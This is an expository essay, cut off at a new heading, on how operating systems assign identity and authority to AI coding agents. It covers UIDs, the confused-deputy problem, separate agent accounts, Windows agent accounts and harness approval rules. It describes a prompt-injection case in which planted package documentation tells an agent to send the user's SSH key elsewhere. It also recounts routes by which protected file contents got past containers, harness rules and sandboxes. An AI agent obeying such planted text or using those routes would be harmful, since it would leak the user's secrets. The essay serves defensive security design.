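# Operating-system identity and authority for AI agents

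## How an operating system decides who is acting

An operating system protects files, network connections and other resources by checking each request against the identity of the process, or running program, that makes it. The kernel, the privileged core of the system, does the checking. An ordinary program cannot access the disk directly. To open a file or start another program, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel either carries out the request or refuses it. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, most of these checks use a user ID (UID), the number of the account under which the process runs.

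AI agents fit this scheme poorly. An agent here is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. A person usually starts the agent from her own terminal, so it runs under her account, and the kernel allows or denies its requests by the same rules as hers.

A language model by itself only produces text. The program that turns the text into action is the harness. People use the word loosely, for anything from a whole product to a test rig, but *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition with four conditions. A harness runs a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation. It gives the model tools to read and change something outside itself. It manages what enters and leaves the model's context, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. It also includes at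 least one control, such as a limit or a verification step, that works even if the model does not follow instructions. A tool call is the model's request that the harness do something, such as edit a file, run a shell command or start a second agent.

That last condition is easy to meet. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all built for programming, and found that the part that decides what may run varies widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about a hundred lines, limits only the cost and the number of steps. OpenAI's Codex CLI combines policy rules, a language model that reviews approvals and an operating-system sandbox. The checks between a model's output and a person's files therefore depend a good deal on which harness she installed, and the kernel is the only checkpoint that all the harnesses share.

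### One file write, from model output to disk

Suppose a programmer named Alice, whose account has UID 1000, asks a coding agent to fix her project's broken build. The agent reads the error messages, starts a sub-agent to run the tests, and decides to change a line in the configuration file `/home/alice/app/build.toml`. The private SSH key she uses to log in to other machines is in `/home/alice/.ssh/id_ed25519`, but the repair does not require it.

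The edit begins as structured text in which the model names a tool, a path and the new content. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, so at this point Alice's machine has only received text. The harness parses the text, applies any permission rules it has, and may wait for Alice's approval. The harness process then makes the system call `open`, with the path and a flag that requests write access. The call doesn't identify the model or include the text that led the model to choose this edit.

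The kernel follows the path directory by directory until it reaches the file's record, which holds the file's owner, group and permission bits. *Credentials in Linux*, part of Linux's own documentation, by Howells, describes the next step as a calculation over a subject (the process), an object (the file) and an action (the write). The kernel takes the subject's credentials from a structure attached to the process, and four kinds of credential matter for the file check.

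The first kind is the user ID, and a process has several because it may need to drop and regain privileges. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the real UID determines who owns the process, the effective UID governs access to most shared resources, the saved UID lets a privileged program switch back and forth, and a Linux-specific filesystem UID governs access to files. The filesystem UID normally equals the effective UID, and for Alice's processes all four are 1000. Group IDs, the second kind, work the same way for sets of accounts. The third kind is Linux capabilities, each of which grants part of the administrator's power. The fourth is a security label, which is present if the machine runs a Linux Security Module that uses labels. These modules add their own checks to the kernel's.

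The kernel checks permission bits, capabilities and security labels in a fixed order. If the process's user ID matches the file's owner, the first three permission bits apply, as the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* explains; otherwise the kernel uses the bits for the group or for everyone else. It checks Linux capabilities only if the permission bits deny access, as the kernel function reproduced by HackerNoon shows. One capability, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, overrides nearly all permission bits, but Alice's ordinary processes do not have it and do not need it for her own file. Finally, the security module compares the process's label with the file's label and may refuse access that the permission bits allowed.

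The permission bits are discretionary access control, which means that a file's owner can change them. The label rules are mandatory access control, which applies to every process and file on the machine and which a file's owner cannot waive. An agent running as Alice can therefore loosen the permissions on any file she owns, but it cannot rewrite a mandatory policy that only the administrator controls.

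If all checks pass, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that refers to the open file. The harness then writes through the descriptor, and the kernel does not check the permission bits again.

Windows decides who is acting in a similar way to Linux. Each process has an access token, a kernel object that holds the security identifiers of the user and the user's groups, a list of privileges and an integrity level. When the process opens a file, the kernel compares the token with the file's security descriptor, which lists who may do what. A child process normally receives a copy of its parent's token, so the processes Alice starts after logging in normally carry a token that identifies her.

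### The same credentials for Alice and for her agent

Suppose Alice gives up on the agent and changes the same line herself in a text editor. The table shows the information available to the kernel in each case. The process IDs are invented.

| Data attached to the process | Alice's editor | Coding agent | Test sub-agent | Used in the file check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User IDs | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | Yes |
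| Groups | Alice's | Alice's | Alice's | Yes |
| Linux capabilities | None | None | None | After a refusal |
| Security label, by default | Alice's session | Alice's session | Alice's session | If a label-based module is active |
| Process ID | 4120 | 4388 | 4391 | No |

Only the process ID differs, and file permissions don't refer to it. The sub-agent matches the others because `fork`, the Unix call that creates a child process, gives the child copies of its parent's user and group IDs. A sub-agent of a sub-agent would also have UID 1000. A harness can also run a sub-agent as a second loop inside its own process, in which case even the process ID is the same.

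The fourth row needs a qualification, because a mandatory policy can assign a label according to the program file that a process executes. An administrator who writes a rule for the harness can therefore give the agent a different label from the editor's. That label identifies only the program, not the person it is running for or the task she gave it, and Alice may use the same program for something else an hour later.

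Because the rows are identical, permission bits can't protect Alice's SSH key from the agent. The key's mode is probably 600, which lets its owner read and write the file and shuts out every other ordinary account. That is about as strict as the mode can be while the key remains useful to her, but the agent runs under her UID and so has the same access. Any mode that shut out the agent would also shut out Alice.

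Security researchers call rights of this kind ambient authority. The agent can use them merely because of the account it runs under. To open the key file, it only has to give the path, and the kernel uses the agent's credentials to decide whether to allow access. A supervising program cannot change a running agent's UID, because on Linux, as Howells notes, a process may alter only its own credentials.

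### Why the label names a person

The arrangement comes from time-sharing, when many people at terminals shared one computer and mainly needed protection from one another. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder explained its logic in terms that still describe Linux rather well. They defined the user as the individual who assumes accountability for the actions of an executing program. At login, the system verifies a password and then marks every process of the session with an unforgeable label. The label identifies the principal, the entity accountable for everything those processes do.

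That label does not identify the program separately from the user. A program was a tool whose author had fixed what it would do, and the user had decided to run it, so she could reasonably answer for the result. One check at the start of the session was enough because she chose whatever ran afterwards.

Saltzer and Schroeder noticed this weak spot. They observed that one person may want two principals, so that she can work on something unimportant under an identity with no access to her valuable data. Their principle of least privilege covers "every program and every user of the system". They also discussed at length what they called the borrowed program, software written by somebody else that runs with all the rights of the person who borrowed it. They gave this problem, ahead of disobedient employees, as the key reason for interest in mandatory controls, which they called nondiscretionary.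 A manager who uses an outside supplier's sorting program has to give it the data, and unless somebody has audited the program completely, he cannot be sure that it will not make an illicit copy.

The theory therefore had room for a program distinct from its user, but a simpler scheme became standard. A full access control list, with an entry for every principal that may use a file, takes up storage and takes time to search. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a popular compromise with exactly three entries, one for the file's creator, one for a group and one for everybody. Unix permission bits have this form, and Howells concedes that they are "of limited use" because they do not let anyone name an arbitrary subject. Linux now supports longer lists, but their entries still refer to users and groups, so an entry cannot specify "Alice's agent, while it repairs the build".

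People accepted the remaining risk because they trusted the software's developers. A user installs a compiler because its developers have a good reputation, and that trust is mostly justified because the compiler behaves consistently.

The personal essay *The Missing Floor* gives the popular version of the complaint, that an agent pretends to be a user because the operating system offers no other way to exist inside it. This is roughly fair as history but too strong as a description of current systems, since an administrator can create a second account and run the agent there. But an account is still the only kind of actor that the permission bits can represent, and a new account carries no information about whose work it does.

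### Hardy's compiler

Trusting a program's author can also fail when the author is trustworthy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was stored in a system directory named SYSX. It collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file, STAT, in the same directory. To allow this, its maintainers gave it a right called the "home files license", which let it write files in SYSX no matter who was running it.

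The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. Another file in SYSX, BILL, held the company's billing records. One user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The compiler then asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler had the right to write in SYSX and allowed the request, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

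No single component had malfunctioned. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse output names in other directories, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the output code predates that directory, and some users have legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the list of forbidden names would need revision whenever somebody added another. The code for debugging output was correct until somebody else gave the compiler an extra right.

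The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which authority to use for a given request. It was a confused deputy, a program that misuses one party's authority at the instigation of another. Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities. But some applications soon needed more than two, and programs could also have authority over things other than files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen boolean operators.

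His answer was the object capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. (It shares little with the Linux capabilities described above beyond the name.) The compiler holds a capability for STAT. The user supplies a capability for the file that should receive his output, and he cannot supply one for BILL because he has none. The compiler never uses its own rights to open a file that the user has only named, so he cannot make it write to BILL by giving it that name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal setting that access control and object capabilities differ fundamentally, which is a reason not to treat them as two notations for the same permissions.

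Linux adopted a small part of the lesson. An open file keeps the credentials of the process that opened it. Howells says this is to prevent confused-deputy attacks, because the descriptor may later pass to a more privileged process, whose rights should not count. Opening a file by name still works much as it did at Tymshare.

### What agents change, and what they leave alone

While looking for the fault, Alice's agent reads the documentation of a software package that her project uses. Somebody has written in it that any AI agent should read the user's SSH key and send it to a certain address. The agent has good reason to read the file. If the model treats this text as an instruction, the harness opens the key under UID 1000 and the kernel allows it.

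This is a confused deputy with the roles changed. At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler exploited it, and the company that installed it lost its records. Here the person who runs the program is the victim, and the attacker has no account on the machine and has only written some text. Hardy mentions a companion problem that is closer to Alice's position. Any program receives authority from the person who runs it, and a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden malicious purpose, exploits that authority. Alice's agent misuses its user's authority as a Trojan horse does, but like the compiler it has no malicious purpose.

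Much of this problem predates AI agents. Any program Alice runs can read her key, including her text editor and the project's test script. The Unix permission model never protected users from their own programs, so agents did not break it.

Agents change the trust that used to fill this gap. Sharma and Shah (2026) argue in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* that operating systems assume stable principals with stable intent and programs that request operations explicitly, whereas agents choose their tools at run time and may act under an adversary's influence. This contrast is too broad, since web browsers routinely run code from strangers and a command shell will run any script it receives. Still, a script's text determines what happens and can be read beforehand. Even a thorough audit of the harness's source code would not let Alice predict whether her agent will open her SSH key this afternoon,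 because that depends on the model, her request and every document the agent reads along the way, including some from people she has never heard of.

The same fact limits how much Hardy's remedy can do by itself. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Semgrep, draws on his story to recommend capabilities for agents. They would certainly help, because an agent that holds only a reference to `build.toml` cannot read the key. But the compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model has no such division, since Alice's request and the planted sentence reach it in one stream of text, and its next action may reflect either. If the task requires two sensitive files, an agent that holds capabilities for both can still use the wrong one.

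### Identity, authority and attribution

The UID serves three purposes at once, and for agents it helps to separate them. Identity concerns which actor is making a request. Authority concerns what that actor may do and who gave it the right. Attribution comes later and concerns which actor the record should assign the action to, and on whose behalf that actor performed it.

When a person works at a terminal, whoever holds the authority to act is also accountable for the action. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and "thus the unit of accountability". That inference is safe as long as programs are only instruments, but they saw that it may not always hold. A system built on capabilities checks only whether a process presents a valid one, regardless of who the process is, and they warned that accountability is hard to pinpoint in such a system.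 It can therefore control authority very well and still attribute actions poorly.

For `build.toml`, the three answers differ. The actor is the agent. Its authority comes from Alice and, if she could express what she meant, would cover the project's files but not her key. The record should show that the agent made the change for Alice as part of the repair she requested. If the test sub-agent made the edit, the record should have one more link. Linux represents all of this with a single user ID, 1000.

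Saltzer and Schroeder also require that a system check every access to every object, which they say implies a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Linux has one if "source" means an account. By default, it has no such way to identify the actor that chose the request, and each of the usual remedies supplies only a part. A separate account distinguishes the agent from Alice but does not show that the agent works for her. A sandbox, an enforced limit on what a process can reach, can keep the agent away from the SSH key, but every file the agent does change still shows UID 1000. Linux's audit system keeps a login UID, which stays the same when a process later switches accounts, but it identifies Alice as the person who logged in for both her own edit and the agent's.

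## Choosing the account an agent runs under

Someone has to choose the account an agent runs under, even if only by accepting the default. The table lists the five realistic choices, roughly in order of their distance from the delegator, the person the agent acts for. Alice is the delegator, and her colleague Bob has an account on the same machine. The IDs are invented.

| Account | What the kernel can tell apart | What the agent can reach at first | Link to Alice |
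|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own, UID 1000 | Nothing, since agent and person match | Everything Alice can reach | Complete, but the agent is invisible |
| Shared service account, UID 990 | Agents from people | Whatever any agent on the machine needs | None |
| One account per agent, UID 2001 | This agent from everyone else | Public files, plus whatever people share with it | By convention only |
| Per-application identity | One program from another | The program's own files, plus whatever people grant it | Depends on the system |
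| Account in a virtual machine | Accounts inside the machine; from outside, only the machine | The virtual machine's files and any shared folder | Outside the virtual machine, if anywhere |

### Alice's own account, or one account for every agent

Running the agent under Alice's own account, UID 1000, is the default and has several advantages. The agent finds her compilers, package caches and Git settings already in place, and every file it creates belongs to her. If an administrator removes her account's access to a project's files, her agent loses access at the same moment. The drawback, as already described, is that the agent can read her SSH key just as she can.

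Service accounts are the traditional way to run a program that doesn't act on behalf of a particular user. On Debian, a web server runs as `www-data` and the PostgreSQL database as `postgres`. No person logs in to these accounts. Separate accounts keep an intruder who takes over the web server from also getting the database's files. This works well because each program has a fixed job and needs a small, stable set of files.

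Suppose an administrator runs every agent on the machine under one shared account, `agents`, with UID 990. The kernel can then distinguish agents from people, and Alice's key is safe. But her agent needs her project and Bob's agent needs his payroll scripts, so UID 990 needs access to both. An instruction planted in the documentation of Alice's project could then make her agent open Bob's payroll scripts, which Alice herself cannot open. In that respect the shared account is worse than the default, since the agent has more authority than the person it works for. Hardy's compiler had a similar arrangement, with one program identity holding rights from several parties. The files that agents make for Alice and Bob also have the same owner, UID 990.

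### A separate account, worked through

Giving Alice's agent an account of its own avoids that mixture. Suppose the administrator gives the account UID 2001 and its own group, GID 2001. The file `build.toml` belongs to Alice (UID 1000) and her group (GID 1000) and has mode 0640. The last three digits set permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else, and each digit adds 4 for reading and 2 for writing. Alice may therefore read and write the file, members of her group may read it, and nobody else may do either.

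When the agent tries to open the file, the kernel compares 2001 with the owner, 1000, then compares the agent's groups with group 1000, and finds no match in either case. It then applies the last digit of the mode, 0, and returns "Permission denied". Reading the SSH key, which has mode 600, fails in the same way. The agent may fail even earlier, because a process needs search permission on every directory along a path and many Linux distributions close home directories to other accounts.

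One way to let the agent edit Alice's `build.toml` is through a shared group. The administrator creates a group for the project, say number 3000, and adds Alice and the agent to it. Alice then assigns the file to that group and changes its mode to 0660, since 0640 would let the agent read the file but not edit it. Programs that were already running keep their old list of groups, so Alice and the agent both have to log in again or restart.

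The other way is an access control list, which Alice can set without the administrator. The command `setfacl -m u:2001:rw build.toml` adds an entry that lets UID 2001 read and write this one file. It also makes the file's mode appear as 0660, because the group digit on a file with such a list shows the most access that any named user or group may have. If Alice sets the mode back to 0640, she reduces the agent's access to reading only, and its next edit fails for no obvious reason.

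She also has to let the agent through her home directory, which is easier to get wrong. Search permission on `/home/alice` lets the agent open any file inside that is readable by everyone, if it knows or guesses the path, even though it can't list the directory. Programs create many files with mode 0644, which are private only while the home directory is closed. The key stays safe because `.ssh` has its own strict mode, but a configuration file containing a password may be exposed. It is cleaner to move the project out of the home directory, to somewhere like `/srv/app`.

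A file belongs to the account that creates it, so a log that the agent writes belongs to the agent's account, 2001. Its mode is typically 0644, which lets Alice read it but not edit it. If the agent creates a directory for build output, she cannot delete the files in it. A default access list on the project directory, which new files inherit, fixes most of these problems if it names both accounts. An existing file can also change owner when the agent edits it. Many editing tools save by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. If the agent can write to the project directory and edits `build.toml` with such a tool, the file then belongs to the agent. A tool that edits the file in place leaves Alice as the owner, so file ownership doesn't reliably show who made the last change.

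The agent's keys and tools need the same attention:

- Compilers in `/usr/bin` work as before, but anything Alice installed under her home directory is out of reach until she shares it or the agent installs its own copy.
- Git has refused since 2022 to operate in a repository that belongs to another account, unless the user marks the directory as safe.
- The agent cannot push code with Alice's SSH key. It needs a key of its own, which is an improvement, because the remote server can then limit that key and revoke it separately.
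- Sharing her key through an access list would backfire. The key's mode would appear as 0640, and OpenSSH would refuse to let Alice herself use it.

This work is not difficult for an experienced administrator, but the default account doesn't require it. Alice normally needs administrator rights to create the account or start a program under it. The agent can't create accounts for its sub-agents or start them under other accounts either, so the test sub-agent also runs as 2001.

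Linux has two partial remedies. The service manager systemd can assign a service an unused user ID when it starts and release the ID when it stops. It also restricts where such a service may write, because any leftover files would otherwise belong to the next service that received the same ID. Many distributions also reserve a block of 65,536 user IDs for each user, who can use them for containers without an administrator's help. A configuration file records which user owns each block, and this is about as close as ordinary Linux comes to letting one account own another.

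The kernel doesn't store an owner for a user ID. An administrator can name the account with UID 2001 `alice-build-agent` so that people know the agent works for Alice, but the kernel doesn't use the name in any check. If Bob starts using the same agent, the name will also mislead people.

### Identities for applications

Android's designers faced a version of this problem years before AI agents, because phone owners often install programs from strangers. They reused the user ID (UID) to separate apps. The system assigns each app its own UID at installation, from 10000 upwards, and that UID owns the app's private files. The kernel's ordinary permission bits then keep a game out of a banking app's data. For contacts, location and other shared resources, a system service looks up the caller's UID and checks whether the phone's owner has granted permission.

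On a device with several users, Android computes an app's UID as 100,000 times the user's number plus the app's number. App 10057 runs as UID 10057 for user 0 and as UID 1010057 for user 10. The kernel treats these as unrelated numbers, but any component that uses the formula can recover both the user and the app from either UID.

The scheme works less well on Alice's desktop. Android apps mostly store their data privately, and the user occasionally gives one a document, but Alice's editor, compiler, Git and agent all constantly use her project directory. An app also keeps the same UID for every task. If an assistant app reads both her mail and the web, a malicious web page that misleads it can make it do anything it is permitted to do with her mail.

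AppContainer, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8, keeps the person in the check itself. A process in an AppContainer has a token with Alice's security identifier and a second identifier for the package, the unit in which Windows installs an app. It may also hold identifiers for named permissions, such as access to the internet. Windows grants a right only if both halves of the token qualify for it:

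rights of the process = rights of the user ∩ rights of the package

If Alice may read and write `build.toml` but the package may only read it, the process may only read it. If the key's access list has no entry that covers the package, the process cannot open the key, even though Alice can. If somebody mistakenly gives the package access to Bob's payroll, an agent running for Alice still cannot open it, because Alice can't. A shared service account does not prevent this access, and a separate account prevents it only as long as nobody mistakenly grants that account access to the payroll.

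The intersection requires extra setup, because most of Alice's files have no entry for the package, and she or the harness must add one for each thing the agent needs. The package identity also refers to software rather than to a task, but a harness could partly work around this by creating a new AppContainer for each job. A desktop program may choose the AppContainer's name, and Windows derives the identifier from that name. The combination of Alice's identity and the package's comes close to a compound principal, an identity made of two parties.

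### When the compiler may read a file and the agent may not

Giving the agent its own identity does not help if the rule has to distinguish the agent from a program that the agent starts. Roy (2026) describes such a case in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*. He runs a coding agent on a program that simulates fluid flow and includes files containing his group's physical models. Some of these models may be unpublished, and others come under licences that forbid passing on the algorithms. The compiler must read the files to build the program, but the agent must not read them, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

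In his arrangement, the agent and the build share one user account inside one container, and the compiler is a child of the agent's shell. He considered fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the agent, and checked whether the container, the harness's permission rules or its sandbox blocked them. None of the three can base a rule on which program is reading the file. The container's choice of account blocked none of the fifteen, and five got past all three mechanisms. One of the five uses the compiler itself, which can print source text instead of compiling it.

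Roy also counted 64 commands that the harness refused during seven weeks of ordinary research in June and July 2026. Only four were classed as attempts on the protected files, though this is a lower bound because his sorting rules considered that category last. Another 28 concerned limits on where the agent could work, 26 concerned destructive commands such as deletions, five were deliberate tests, and one fitted no category. In 54 cases the agent had chained several commands together and the harness refused the whole chain because of one of them. The record is therefore mostly evidence that the harness interrupted ordinary work. It contains no refusals by the harness's built-in file tools, and Roy warns that the counts do not support a rate.

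The analysis of the fifteen routes covers only one deployment, no second person checked the classification, and Roy tried only two of the routes, both against decoy files. He also writes from the position of an ordinary user. An administrator could install a kernel policy that assigns different labels to the agent and the compiler, and Roy does not dispute that this would express the reading rule.

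He suggests that an ordinary user can put the protected files under a second account that acts as a broker. The agent submits a revision of its code, and the second account runs a build recipe that the agent cannot edit and returns a filtered reply. This is a good use of a separate account, but it only approximates the rule, because compiler error messages quote the lines they refer to. If the broker returns these messages, some protected text leaks. If it returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent can no longer use the errors to correct its edits, which was the reason for having an agent.

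Unix offers an administrator a more direct method. She could mark the compiler as a set-user-ID program, so that it runs under an account that can read the models no matter who starts it. The agent, running under 2001, still could not open the files itself. But like Tymshare's compiler, this one would have authority that its caller lacks, and the agent could use the compiler to print them. Roy concludes that an exemption for the compiler must not be available to whichever process starts the compiler, and he found no system with that property.

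### An account inside a virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel and therefore its own accounts. The agent can be UID 1000 or even the administrator inside the machine without being either on Alice's computer. The host kernel has no record of these accounts and treats the whole virtual machine as one process. That process runs under the account of whoever started it, who may well be Alice. If she shares her project folder with the machine, a process on the host usually writes the files, and the recorded owner of a new file depends on how she configured the sharing.

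The agent can reach only what is in the machine and what Alice shares with it, so it can't reach her key unless she copies it in. The link between the agent and Alice has to come from outside the machine. Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which agents borrow a cloud computer from a shared pool and return it after the task. Each agent has its own ID in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts for organisations, and audit logs distinguish its activity from a person's. A shared pool needs such a directory because the same machine may be used for someone else's work the next day.

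### Windows agent accounts

Microsoft has also built the separate account into Windows. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced agent accounts together with Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in a person's applications. The agent gets a standard account, without administrator rights, and a person shares files with it through the ordinary Windows access lists, as she would with another user of the same computer.

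Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a setting that lets Windows create a separate account for each agent. The account comes with an Agent Workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent can work while the person does something else. The setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the device.

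An agent can request access to six folders in the person's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the earliest previews, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to all six. Later preview builds ask for consent by default, and the person can choose for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The agent can also use applications installed for all users and any folder open to every authenticated account.

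For Alice, these defaults would protect the SSH key, since `.ssh` is not one of the six folders. But if her project is under Documents, the agent that edits one configuration file can also read her tax return, and if the project is elsewhere, the agent cannot open it without a further grant.

Windows can also use an agent account to run servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents call outside tools. These servers then have no direct access to the user's files or credentials. But file access is another permission that is coarse, according to Microsoft's developer documentation. The user grants it to the application that uses the servers, and every server the application uses receives it. For example, if a user approves file access because a document converter needs it, the application's weather tool receives it too.

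Windows treats the agent as one more user, as can be seen in the preview's known issues. A person who tries to shut down the computer while Copilot is working may see a warning that "Someone else is still using this PC." In some managed organisations, profiles for agent accounts remain after the agent has finished. Treating agents as users also helps administrators, who will be able to manage and observe them with familiar account and event-log tools, according to Microsoft's November 2025 announcement.

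Microsoft presented Agent Workspace as a preview throughout this documentation. A newer system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), reached general availability in October 2026. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* dates the release to 7 October. MXC lets a developer declare the files and network destinations an agent needs, then picks a container to enforce the list. Like the workspace, its session containers use a distinct Windows account and a separate desktop. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* includes session containers in its description of the release and labels only the virtual-machine option as experimental.

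But Alice's coding agent would probably not get one of these accounts. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends session isolation for long-running work and desktop automation, but process isolation for coding agents, because it is faster and stays within the user's own environment. GitHub's Copilot CLI has adopted process isolation. According to IlSoftware.it, the process containers use mechanisms based on AppContainer. Microsoft therefore prefers to run the most common kind of agent on a programmer's machine under the user's account, with an identity for the software, rather than under a new account.

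Origin examined the source code of the June preview and quotes its notice that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The notice predates the general release, but it is a reason to look for an updated statement before relying on the containers. Microsoft's release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, says only that Windows will "soon" let Entra help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. A session container already has a different local account, but the company-wide distinction was not yet available at the time of the announcement.

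MXC also runs on macOS and Linux, but without the separate account. Its process containers use the Seatbelt sandbox on macOS and the Bubblewrap sandbox on Linux, and Clubic reports that session containers exist only on Windows. An administrator can create a second account by hand on macOS or Linux, and an agent that comes as an Android app gets a UID like any other app, but these are general mechanisms that predate agents. It is unclear whether Apple, Google or a Linux distribution has shipped an account type made for agents, and the limits of Microsoft's toolkit are not evidence either way.

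### Is a separate account enough?

Attahri argues that an operating system can describe an agent only as a user, a service account or "other", and that all three are wrong. An agent is not a user, because a user is a person who can answer for what she does. A service account belongs to a program with a fixed job, but an agent's job changes with each request. "Other", if it refers to the last class in the Unix permission bits, means everyone except the owner and the group, so it identifies nobody.

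An obvious reply to Attahri is that the problem is with the vocabulary and not the mechanism, because a UID is only a number. The kernel doesn't distinguish UIDs that belong to people from those that don't, and `www-data` was never a person who could be held responsible. Android assigns UIDs to apps, and the permission bits work as they did before. If Alice's agent has its own account and she can write access lists, she can give it access to `build.toml` but not to her key.

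I think the reply is right on the point as stated. A misleading account name does no harm if every check gives the right result, and most checks do when one agent works for one person on one project under a separate account. Windows agent accounts are decent evidence that separate accounts can be made usable for people who don't know what a UID is.

But the reply is weaker than it seems, because several of Alice's needs depend on how two accounts are related. Suppose she leaves the project and the administrator removes her from its group. Her agent's account stays in the group, because nothing in the kernel connects it to hers. Microsoft rightly says that an agent must not have any permissions that the user who started it lacks, but with separate accounts somebody has to keep two sets of access lists consistent to ensure this. AppContainer avoids the problem because the user's own rights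 must also permit every access.

If every account is to identify one person and one agent, twenty programmers with five agents each need a hundred accounts. Even then, if Alice gives the same agent two jobs at once, both run under the same account, so the job that should see only `build.toml` can also use anything she made accessible to the other. She could ask for an account for each job, but an administrator, or a privileged program acting for one, would have to create it, write its access lists, record that it was Alice's, and clean up after it when the job ends.

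## Restricting what an agent can do: harness rules and kernel sandboxes

Most people who want tighter limits on an agent still run it under their own account and restrict it there. The harness can check a tool call before the tool makes any system calls, or the kernel can check the system calls.

If Alice's agent follows the planted sentence and tries to read her SSH key, a harness rule might compare the requested path with a list of forbidden directories and refuse the tool call, so the kernel never receives a request. With a sandbox, the harness passes the command on and the kernel refuses to open the file. Either way, the agent gets an error and the key stays private. The two differ if the agent then tries another tool, because a harness rule covers only the code where a programmer put it.

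### Rules inside the harness

The simplest harness rules are lists. An allow list contains commands that may run without the user's approval, such as `git status`. A deny list contains commands or patterns that the harness refuses, such as anything that begins with `rm`. A command that matches neither list usually needs the user's approval. These rules can make distinctions that file permissions can't. Alice can allow `git commit` and refuse `git push`, although both run the same program under the same account, because the harness checks the full text of a command before running it.

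Matching commands by their text is also a weakness, because a single list entry for `make test` covers whatever the project's build files contain when the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limitation in every kind of existing automated approver. They evaluate a command's wording, although its behaviour depends on the code it invokes and the state of the project.

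With an approval prompt, the harness shows a person the proposed action and waits for their decision. Most harnesses offer several permission modes. Typically, the strictest requires approval for every change, a middle mode allows file edits but requires approval for commands, and a bypass mode (users often call it YOLO mode) requires no approval.

A model-based reviewer is a second language model that takes the place of the person who would approve the agent's actions. It receives each proposed action with some context and either allows or blocks it. Codex CLI has one, and so does Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, where it is called auto mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but enterprise customers still have to switch it on.

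### How well people and models review commands

Claude Code users approve roughly 93% of permission prompts according to an Anthropic engineering post, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so these rates don't show that users are careless.

Counting the dangerous commands that people stop is more informative. Hyrax reports that in the comparison behind the new default, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, though it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but the testers' decline is hard to explain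 except by fatigue.

People seem to read plans more closely than commands. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes. Some of those rejections surely concern the approach rather than safety, but a plan does give the user much more to judge than a typical prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that most prompts in deployed products show one raw command on a single line. File edits and plans get richer presentations, such as a view of the changed lines.

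In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed that they read permission requests carefully. The true share is probably lower, since the figure is self-reported. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They have apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

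*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports, 105 of which involved a weakness in the user's review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems.

Wu and colleagues try to fix the uninformative prompt with Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandboxed copy of the workspace and gives a separate approver a short report of the effects. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it discards them and tells the agent why. On SABER, a set of test tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems. On a second set, which the researchers built themselves and which hides the harmful behaviour inside tools that the command invokes, the figures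 were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless counterparts of the dangerous tasks. Approval based on effects looks clearly better than approval based on text, though discarding changes can't undo a message that has already left the machine.

If a kernel sandbox prevents a command from writing outside the project or using the network, the harness has less reason to ask the user about it. InfoQ (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using its reviewer, a classifier, in isolated environments, because the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the user's machine.

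### A check on one tool

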